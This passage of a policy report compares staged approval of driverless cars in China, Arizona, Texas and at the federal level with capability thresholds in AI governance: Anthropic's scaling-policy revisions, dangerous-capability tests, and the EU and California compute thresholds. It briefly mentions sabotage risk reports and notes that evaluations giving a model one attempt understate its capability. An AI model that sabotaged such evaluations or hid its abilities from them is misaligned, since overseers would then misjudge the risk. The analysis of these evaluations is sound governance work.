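The trials were also tiny at first. Three cars that each drive 60,000 km a year would take almost five years to cover the distance that American drivers average per reported crash.

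More carmakers have permission to test Level 3 cars than to put them into use. When the ministry issued the first two permits for use, more than ten Chinese makers already held Level 3 test licences. In October 2026 Volkswagen announced a permit to test Level 3 cars in Hefei. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, points out that the permit does not allow Volkswagen to sell such cars, and that the company did not say how many cars or which roads it covers.

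A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading in August 2026, would make a bigger difference. Owners could use automated driving wherever the car's design conditions allowed, once the car had passed a test of whether it obeys traffic rules and they had registered it. The maker or importer would be responsible for traffic offences in automated mode, and would have to prove any claim that the system was not involved. Jiaxing, a city near Shanghai, had put that responsibility on the vehicle's owner or manager. Its rule had been in force for less than four months when the national bill appeared, so legislators had little time to see which approach works better.

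### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police said the preliminary cause was a system fault and reported no injuries, according to FintecDaily. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number of cars at 100 or more, some on elevated roads. Apollo Go suspended its service in the city the next day.

According to a fuller account in 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the emergency stop they are designed to make when they cannot continue safely. Several other vehicles hit stopped cars from behind, and one passenger waited almost two hours on an elevated road because the emergency button and the back-seat screen brought no help.

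None of this is an official finding, but if it is right, each car did roughly what its designers intended. A single car that stops in its lane with its hazard lights on is a nuisance, but when a hundred do so on the ring roads at once, they also block the staff who are supposed to rescue them.

The outage caused so much disruption only because the fleet was large, which fits Gans's view that people learn about harm through wide use. But an engineer could have discovered the underlying behaviour with a single car, by cutting its connection on a test track, watching where it stopped, and asking what would happen if every car in Wuhan did the same. A simple test could also have revealed Cruise's fault, but the permits did not require one.

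After the Baidu outage, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the government had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, and that three agencies had called in officials from the pilot cities and told them to carry out self-reviews (The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026)). Companies could not add robotaxis, start pilots or enter new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters could not confirm Bloomberg's report at the time, but later reports that the freeze had ended support it. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that China was authorising robotaxis again. Permits resumed only in some cities, and the developer Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen (AutoTechInsight's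 *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*).

The freeze worked like a temporary quota. It held back companies whose cars had not failed, whereas California suspended Cruise and let Waymo keep running. But there was a reason to include those companies, since their cars might also have depended on a remote connection and nobody had yet checked.

China did worse at explaining what went wrong. In early April a Wuhan transport official promised that the city would publish the results of its investigation. Apollo Go was operating again in three outer districts by early August, but a month later Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Permits therefore resumed before Baidu had given other companies and the public an explanation they could learn from.

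### Supervised cars

Far more people in China use supervised systems than robotaxis. In the first half of 2026, 70.5% of new passenger cars sold there had Level 2 systems, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026).

The best-known crash happened in March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier at motorway roadworks in Anhui province and three people died. Xiaomi said its supervised system had been driving at 116 km/h and warned of an obstacle a few seconds before the impact. The driver had taken over but could not avoid the barrier. The next month, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do.

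A mandatory standard for supervised systems followed in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers functions, data recording, safety guarantees and user training (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*). Because the standard for higher levels is due six months later, a maker in China will gain much less by calling its system Level 2 than a maker in California does.

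### What GB 44721-2026 requires

The standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, came out on 30 July 2026. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking. Its requirements fall into five areas:

- **Driving tasks.** The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver. The standard sets requirements for particular scenarios, and the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state when the system can't continue.
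- **Human-machine interaction.** The car must show clearly when automated driving is ready, on or off. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is able to take over, and must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond to a request.
- **User notices.** Makers must explain the system's limits and the user's duties through channels such as the dashboard and websites as well as the owner's manual.
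- **Safety assurance.** Makers must manage safety from design until after sale, and keep a safety file. Assessors review the company, audit the file and then confirm the results with simulation, track and road tests by a third party.
- **Remote assistance.** The version that the drafters completed on 16 June required the car to handle the situation by itself when the connection is unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网.

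The last requirement addresses the problem in Wuhan but may not prevent a repeat. The cars there did act by themselves when the connection failed, by stopping in the road. Whether the requirement would rule this out depends largely on whether an assessor would accept stopping as a reasonable response on an elevated ring road.

The new standard replaces a voluntary one from September 2024. Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) reproduces the older standard's scope. The comparison below is based on the subjects that each standard lists.

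| Matter | 2024 standard | 2026 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Mandatory from 1 July 2027 |
| Driving and fallback | Listed | Listed |
| Human-machine interaction | Listed | Listed |
| User notices | Not listed separately | Listed |
| Safety assurance by the maker | Not listed separately | Listed |
| Remote assistance | Not listed separately | Listed, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) |

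The ministry will enforce the standard when it approves products, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a briefing for European companies. China has regulated automated driving in stages, by place, speed and type of user, but the standard covers both levels, so binding technical rules for driverless (Level 4) cars will take effect on the same day as those for Level 3 cars.

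### Whether the trials informed the standard

The Level 3 pilot probably contributed little to the national standard. The ministry issued the first two permits in December 2025. At a meeting in Geneva the next month, China said it had based its national rules on the draft of the UN's global regulation and added more detailed provisions of its own. The drafters completed their text in June, when the first cars had been on the road for about six months.

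Local trials had more time to influence the national standard. The ministry says that China supplied data from test tracks, public roads and vehicles in use while helping to draft the UN text, so evidence from the cities may have reached the standard through that text. But the ministry does not specify which requirements the evidence changed. The most likely is the clause on remote assistance, which was in a draft completed eleven weeks after the Wuhan outage, though the clause could have been written before the outage.

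The new rules' link to earlier work is clearer in the test methods. China issued voluntary standards for track tests in 2022, road tests in 2024 and simulation in January 2026, and assessors will use all three to check compliance with the new rules. Laboratories could therefore practise the methods before a maker's right to sell a car depended on the results.

Published safety data are too thin to show whether Chinese robotaxis are safer than human drivers. In November 2026 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times better than that of human drivers (Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026)). Checking this would require knowing how many crashes the cars had, how serious they were, where they happened and which human drivers Baidu used for comparison. Baidu should have enough driving experience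 to compare injury rates, since its 240 million driverless kilometres (about 149 million miles) are 38 times the distance needed to test the American injury rate, but they are only about half the distance needed to test the death rate.

Companies already send operating data to city platforms, and a separate standard has made recorders for automated driving data mandatory since January 2026. In September 2026, the industry ministry began drafting a mandatory standard for reporting safety events to a national platform. Drafting is scheduled to take 18 months, so the ministry will probably start enforcing GB 44721-2026 at least eight months before the reporting standard is ready.

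## Texas, Arizona and the federal government: driverless vehicles without permit stages

Arizona and Texas don't require a company to log a minimum distance before it can charge for driverless rides, while some Chinese districts require thousands of kilometres. In either state, a driverless car may carry paying passengers if it meets a few general conditions, and the company itself certifies that it does. The two states are useful to compare with California because Waymo runs much the same cars and software in all three.

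### Arizona's two orders

Governor Doug Ducey signed Arizona's first executive order on automated vehicles in 2015. The order directed state agencies to support testing and required a licensed person to monitor and operate the car, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. When Uber moved its cars out of San Francisco in December 2016, Arizona officials advertised the state's lack of "special permits or licensing" in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016).

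In November 2017 Waymo announced that it was testing cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. Ducey's second order, in March 2018, set conditions for such cars. It required a company to state in writing that its vehicle met the legal requirements. The state could suspend a company that broke the law, and it suspended Uber's tests within days of the Tempe crash that month.

Arizona put much of this order into statute in 2021. A company must now file two documents under the rules in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*. The first is a plan for how police should deal with the car. The second is a statement that the car complies with federal law, can obey traffic law, is registered and insured, and will reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails. The department can order a company that has not filed them to stop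 operating immediately.

Arizona therefore had conditions in force more than two years before Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in Phoenix. But those conditions consist of promises, and the car does not have to pass a test.

### Texas's law of 2017

Google had been testing self-driving cars in Austin since 2015, when Texas had no law on them. According to Roads & Bridges' *New law allows driverless vehicles on Texas roads*, some manufacturers told officials that the lack of a law made them wary of testing in traffic. A law can therefore encourage companies to test even if it adds duties.

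A 2017 Texas law added few requirements for driverless vehicles. A vehicle had to be able to obey traffic law, carry a recorder, meet federal standards, and be registered and insured. For traffic tickets, the law treated the owner of the driving system as the operator. It also barred cities and state agencies from adding rules.

General Motors and Waymo testified for the bill, and nobody testified against it, according to the House Research Organization's *SB 2205* (2017), an analysis for Texas legislators. Supporters argued that automated vehicles had so far proved safer than human drivers, but no company had yet driven enough miles without a driver to know whether that was true. Some critics wanted higher insurance requirements because a small firm that retrofitted cars might be unable to pay for the damage those cars caused. Supporters replied that an automated car would do no more damage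 in a crash than any other car. That may be true of a single crash, but a software fault can cause the same crash in every car that has it.

### The 2025 law

Texas began to require state authorisation eight years later, through S.B. 2807. The bill was originally meant to let trucking companies give safety equipment to independent contractors without the risk that a court would treat the contractors as employees. The House added the driverless rules at a late stage, but the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) still gives only the original purpose.

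Texas most likely made the change because driverless vehicles had arrived in large numbers. Waymo opened its Austin service to the public in March 2025. That spring Aurora, a developer of automated trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, though it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Tesla was preparing to start in Austin. By 2026 Waymo served four Texas cities, and people in Austin had complained dozens of times about its cars stalling, speeding and crashing, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles*.

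The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but officials still had to write the detailed rules. The last of these came into force on 27 February 2026, and companies have needed an authorisation since 28 May, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. By then, Waymo had been carrying the public in Austin for over a year.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires the state's motor vehicle department to approve any complete application for authorisation. An applicant makes much the same promises as in Arizona and gives the state's public safety department a plan for police and firefighters. The authorisation is free and never expires.

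| | Arizona | Texas, 2017 to May 2026 | Texas since 28 May 2026 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To start a paid driverless service | Written statement and police plan | Nothing to file with the state | Authorisation, which the state must grant if the papers are complete | Permits from two agencies, in stages |
| Minimum test distance | None | None | None | 50,000 miles per phase for cars |
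| How long approval lasts | No expiry stated | Not applicable | Until the state withdraws it | Until the state suspends or revokes it |

### Stopping a dangerous car in Texas

The Texas department can now restrict or suspend a company whose cars have caused serious injury or are likely to. The law sets out the procedure:

1. The department sends the company its evidence and a reasonable period to correct the problem.
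2. If the company fixes the problem and certifies that it has done so, with an explanation, it keeps its authorisation.
3. If it doesn't, the department issues a decision. The company has ten days to request a review, and the department has ten more to complete it. Only then do the cars have to stop.
4. The company can ask for a hearing. If the state fails to hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the authorisation returns automatically.

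If the department allowed two weeks for the correction, a company that didn't make it could keep operating its vehicles for 34 days. Yet the department can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork.

Once California's DMV found out what had happened in the Cruise crash, it could stop the cars the same day. In Texas, a timed process would only have started at that point, and Cruise could have kept its authorisation by certifying a fix.

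The injury threshold also excludes many of the problems that concerned San Francisco. The Texas department says it is unlikely to act on complaints that don't involve serious injury, so a car that blocks a bus lane is left to the police. Cities still can't make their own rules for driverless vehicles.

The department has limited data to guide the use of its powers. The law requires a recorder in every car but does not require regular reports of mileage, stoppages or remote assistance. The department's main new source of data is a form it opened when enforcement began, which the public and police can use to report dangerous driving.

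In autumn 2025 Austin's school district counted at least 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus, including some after the company had changed its software to prevent it. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. Under the old law, neither the city nor the district could order it to stop, and the state's new powers were not yet enforceable. The remedy came through the federal regulator, NHTSA, which was already investigating similar behaviour. Waymo recalled its software that December.

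### What the federal government controls

A company does not need NHTSA's permission to put driverless software in an ordinary car. Federal safety standards cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none covers how well an automated system drives. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so the company could build a fleet of almost 4,000 without a federal exemption.

A car without manual controls needs a federal exemption if it doesn't meet standards written for human drivers. In July 2026 NHTSA granted the first such exemption for commercial robotaxis, allowing Zoox to put up to 2,500 of its purpose-built vehicles a year into commercial service for two years. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the exemption's conditions can change as the technology does.

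The exemption is a form of staging by scale, but it applies to the wrong feature. The federal limit on numbers covers only cars without pedals, regardless of how good the driving system is. Removing the pedals does take away a backup, since a firefighter can't climb in and drive the car off, but the main risk comes from the software.

In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, which would help Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). The cars would still have to meet the same standard for stopping. NHTSA is also revising its rules on mirrors, wipers, lighting and displays, and says that exemptions may become unnecessary after these changes. The 2,500 limit on exempted vehicles would then no longer apply to these cars.

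Standards for the driving itself will take longer. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants tests of "behavioral competencies" that let a manufacturer know with certainty whether a vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). American law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, so NHTSA can't simply rely on a safety case as the UN rules do. Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. But the agency has not yet published its first request for comments, and the $5 million research partnership meant to supply the evidence runs for three years from July 2026.

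If both efforts keep to schedule, the agency could remove its only limit on fleet size before it has any test of how the cars drive. It would still have recalls, and it could use state traffic tickets as evidence of a defect. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) draws that link from the transport department's September strategy.

Recalls work best on faults that someone can describe and fix. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and firefighters. The agency said this was not a rare edge case, but it set no standard and only called the companies to meetings. San Francisco had documented more than 50 such incidents three years earlier.

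### The bills of 2026

Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to turn that letter into law. The bill would require companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and clear an area within two minutes of an official notice (Fischer, 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). California's DMV adopted the same time limits in April. If Congress passes the bill, the whole country will benefit from what California learned while overseeing driverless cars.

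The main federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require makers to submit safety cases and would stop states from regulating the design and performance of automated vehicles. It would also let makers deploy more vehicles that don't meet existing standards. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February, after its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support. The responsible committee later passed a broader vehicle safety bill without any major provisions on automated vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

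A framework for automated trucks and buses has advanced further. It is part of a $580 billion transport bill that a different House committee approved in May with only two votes against, though the bill was still not law in mid-November. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead that committee from January, has said he won't start from scratch, as Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

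### How safe the driverless fleets are

Public crash data come mainly from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since June 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more serious crashes involving Level 2 systems. In April 2025 the Trump administration kept the order but promised to cut what it considered unnecessary reporting, according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*. The order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a company's crash rate without its help.

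Waymo publishes its mileage. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company combined it with the federal reports in a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study covered 56.7 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. It compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road.

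| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes with another vehicle at junctions | 96% lower |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% lower |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% lower |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 82% lower |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% lower |

The authors had an interest in the result, and human drivers don't report every crash, so the benchmark depends partly on an adjustment. But companies must report their crashes by law, and differences this large would remain even with a fair amount of error. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similar gap in liability claims over 25.3 million miles, with 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Claims are a useful check because the other party in a crash has a strong incentive to file one.

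The mileage was about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock's test of death rates requires. The comparison also left out freeways, where Waymo's cars later drove into construction zones. Crash counts would also have missed much of the trouble, because they don't include cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting a child or block an ambulance.

These results apply only to Waymo. No other American company had driven nearly as many miles without a driver by the end of the period Kusano studied. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that comparisons with human drivers vary in scope and findings.

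Waymo drove more miles in Phoenix than in any other city, so a large part of this good record comes from a place without permit stages. The record shows that a careful company can run a safe service under Arizona's rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules themselves are enough, because Arizona also benefits from California's regulation. For example, Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide in November 2026 after an order from California's DMV, and Texas and Arizona benefited without having to investigate. Texas could not count on the same protection if a company operated only there.

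### Did the failed bills cost lives?

In 2017 Congress considered the first SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed, and the AV START Act, but neither became law. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer blame this failure for some of the more than 278,000 deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They argue that earlier and wider use of driverless cars would have prevented many of them. They call such deaths an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can name the people a delayed technology would have saved.

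This is a stronger version of the argument in *The Enemy of Good*, because it concerns years that have already passed. It depends on whether the missing statute delayed the cars.

Law was not the main obstacle for most robotaxis. Texas opened its roads to driverless cars in September 2017 and barred its cities from interfering, and cars with ordinary controls needed no federal exemption. Yet Cruise began driverless rides in Austin only in late 2022, and Waymo took seven and a half years to open there. Texas Public Radio (2017) pointed out that in 2017 California had more rules than Texas and more companies testing. However, many of those companies were also based in California.

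Mark Fagan attributes the slow growth to technology and the public's hesitation. He told The Regulatory Review that developers have to drive through each new area repeatedly to map it and train the system, which takes time and money. Frazier and Thierer count only ten cities that have authorised automated vehicles, but Texas cities have no power to authorise or refuse them. The low number mostly reflects where companies were ready to operate.

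The law did hold back some vehicles. General Motors asked NHTSA in 2022 for permission to deploy a Cruise robotaxi without a steering wheel and still had no decision when it shelved the vehicle in 2024. The 2017 bills would have raised each manufacturer's annual limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to as many as 100,000. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), from the law firm Covington, says manufacturers have long seen the exemption process as a roadblock. But Cruise still carried passengers in converted Chevrolet Bolts.

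Heavy trucks are a better example of law limiting deployment. Aurora planned to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 on routes such as Dallas to Laredo and Fort Worth to Phoenix, while California did not even allow testing until April of that year. But a state rule caused California's delay, and the 2017 bills did not cover heavy trucks.

The number of lives at stake also depends on fleet size. Suppose 4,000 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year, or 200 million miles in total. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance, so even perfect cars would save only about two lives a year. A fleet a hundred times larger would save at most about 220, in a country where almost 40,000 people die on the roads each year. The bills' failure could have led to thousands of deaths only if passing them would have produced millions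 of working robotaxis by the early 2020s, when no company had a system ready to drive them.

Frazier and Thierer could reply that a larger early market would have attracted more investment and improved the cars sooner, with the main benefit coming in the 2030s. That may be true, in which case the harm from delay is larger than calculated here. But a federal law in 2017 would also have opened the market to companies like Uber, whose car killed Herzberg the next year, and several more crashes like hers might have slowed the whole industry.

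### National standards before expansion

Safety groups, by contrast, want stricter evaluation before wider use. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that the group had "grave concerns" about the federal authority the new SELF DRIVE Act would assert (Brooks, 2026). If Congress bars states from judging how well a vehicle drives and NHTSA does not yet have a test for it, nobody will judge it before wider use. California's safety case requirement could be among the first rules preempted, although the bill would require a federal safety case.

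Waiting for a complete national standard also carries risks. NHTSA hopes to finish its tests by January 2029, and Waymo's record suggests that a freeze on driverless cars until the tests are ready would lead to more injuries on the streets where Waymo's cars now drive. Officials would also lose most of the driving that could teach them what to test.

Congress could avoid both problems by leaving state powers in place until the federal tests are in force, and by requiring every driverless fleet to report its mileage, stoppages and traffic violations as well as its crashes. In a letter to Congress, Transport Secretary Sean Duffy asked for part of this, including mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. He also asked Congress to lift the caps on deployment and to let a voluntary pilot programme override state law.

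## Capability thresholds at AI companies and in AI law

NHTSA still has no test of how well an automated car drives. People who want to regulate general AI systems in stages face a harder version of that problem, because a chatbot has no speed or route to limit. Most of them rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability that trigger added safeguards or duties. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the first such schemes in September 2023. The company described the nearer stages in detail and deliberately left the hardest ones for later.

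### Anthropic's policy of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that require laboratories to take stricter precautions with deadlier germs. Level 1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program, and Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. A model would reach Level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or a textbook would, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own.

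Anthropic specified safeguards for Levels 2 and 3. It left Level 4 and above largely undefined because, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, it was hard to know what would suit models several generations away. To cover the gap, it promised to define Level 4 before it trained a Level 3 model. It also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

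In March 2025 Anthropic added thresholds beyond Level 3. One covered models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Two others covered models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher and models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

Anthropic first used the Level 3 safeguards that May, when it released Claude Opus 4. It wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold, but couldn't rule it out. The safeguards included software that screens requests and answers for help with weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

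This is a fairly good result for staging. Anthropic had described the safeguards twenty months before it needed them, and says that the policy led its staff to build better filters. But eight days before the release, it narrowed the security standard, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, to exclude sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been. But Anthropic could revise the standard because it sets its own, whereas a carmaker can't change the UN's braking requirements before its approval test.

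Anthropic only partly kept its promise about Level 4. It had said which abilities would take a model past Level 3, but nine months after it began using the Level 3 safeguards, it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined".

### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pause on its own. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals, which it doesn't treat as binding, and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

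Anthropic gave several reasons. Its staff often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt governments to step in, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for the higher levels were also more than any one company could achieve alone. RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers and judged it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined Level 4 loosely enough to comply, but said this would defeat the purpose.

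It also argued that pausing alone could backfire, because if a careful company stopped and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (announcement quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

Critics objected that Anthropic had replaced a rule with its own judgement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would release a model whenever it found its own arguments reasonable, though he preferred an open retreat to a quiet change just before a release. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the new flexibility as better than tying the company to the mast. That comparison arguably supports the critics, because Odysseus had his crew tie him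 to the mast knowing that he would want to change his mind.

The argument about competitors is serious, but it already applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, Anthropic had learned that governments and rivals would not turn its thresholds into common rules. The promise had also never constrained Anthropic much, because the Level 3 safeguards proved affordable, and the company dropped the promise to pause before reaching the levels where it might have done so. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of technology speed limits includes the risk that whoever sets a limit will have reason to abandon it partway, and here Anthropic had set the limit for itself.

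Leaving a stage undefined hides how hard its requirements will be to meet. Defining Level 4 in 2023 might have shown much earlier, when governments had more time to help, that no company could meet its security requirements alone, though it would not have made them achievable.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it is still free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in under five months. It still includes an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

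### How a company decides that a model has crossed a line

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show why its staff were so often unsure. In 2026 it had two, a lower one for help with producing known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. Anthropic reports its conclusions in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests and risks. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

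The quickest tests are sets of questions about laboratory work. Anthropic says that its models now pass most of them, so it can no longer cite low scores as evidence of low risk. But passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because knowing how to grow a virus is different from managing to do it.

A better test measures what people can do with the model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes having novices attempt the steps of a simulated attack, some with access to a model and some without, and comparing their success rates. In biological tests, the novices can work with harmless organisms that require the same skills as dangerous ones.

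*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

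A company learns little from a result like this. With about 77 people in each group and a success rate of 7% without AI, a trial would miss a true doubling of that rate about seven times in ten. A larger trial would be more sensitive but slower and more expensive. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and by then the companies had released stronger models. Anthropic reports the same difficulty with a laboratory trial it supported.

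The result also depends on how hard the testers try. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. If a model succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. A company that gives the model one attempt would therefore be much less likely to see it succeed than a criminal who gives it ten.

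Biology thresholds are harder to check than a car's speed, which a speedometer measures in a second regardless of who is driving. They describe what a person could do with the model, so the result varies with that person's training, equipment and patience. The higher threshold is even harder to test, because no one can ethically run a trial in which volunteers try to invent a weapon. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Anthropic had reworded the higher threshold in May to match the danger it had in mind more closely, so judgements from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

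The ability to do AI research is no easier to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work described in its first research threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It chose to write a sabotage risk report for each clearly stronger model anyway. This is sensible, because the safeguard no longer depends on a measurement that is hard to make.

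Outsiders have trouble checking these judgements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, similarly concluded that public models' research skills are becoming harder to measure as the models improve. A regulator that relied on a company's own tests would be as vulnerable as California was when it relied on Cruise's account of a crash.

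### Counting computation in Europe and California

Legislators have mostly avoided these judgements by relying on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

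California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. They must publish a report before releasing a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

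A common rule of thumb puts the training computation at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is over the European line and well under the Californian one.

The main advantage of using training computation as the measure is that a developer can work it out before training starts, so the duties can begin before a dangerous model exists. Duties based on laboratory trials cannot begin that early. But computation is only an input to a model's capability. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many governments were relying on the assumption that ever larger training runs lead to more capable models, at a time when companies were turning to other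 methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) attributes this disclosure, made in December 2026, to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. Unless earlier or later rounds of training push the total over 10^26, SB 53's reporting duties don't apply to these models, although they are among the most capable in the world. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but a less careful company might not.

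The gap will probably grow. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A few weeks later, it would also fall below the European threshold. Britain's Parliament made a similar choice in 1896, when it used weight to separate light motor cars from heavy locomotives. That worked for a while because heavy machines were more dangerous.

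The European Commission can change its threshold without a new Act, and can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. From 2027 a Californian department must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. The European design is better suited to a proxy that will go out of date, provided that the Commission notices in time.

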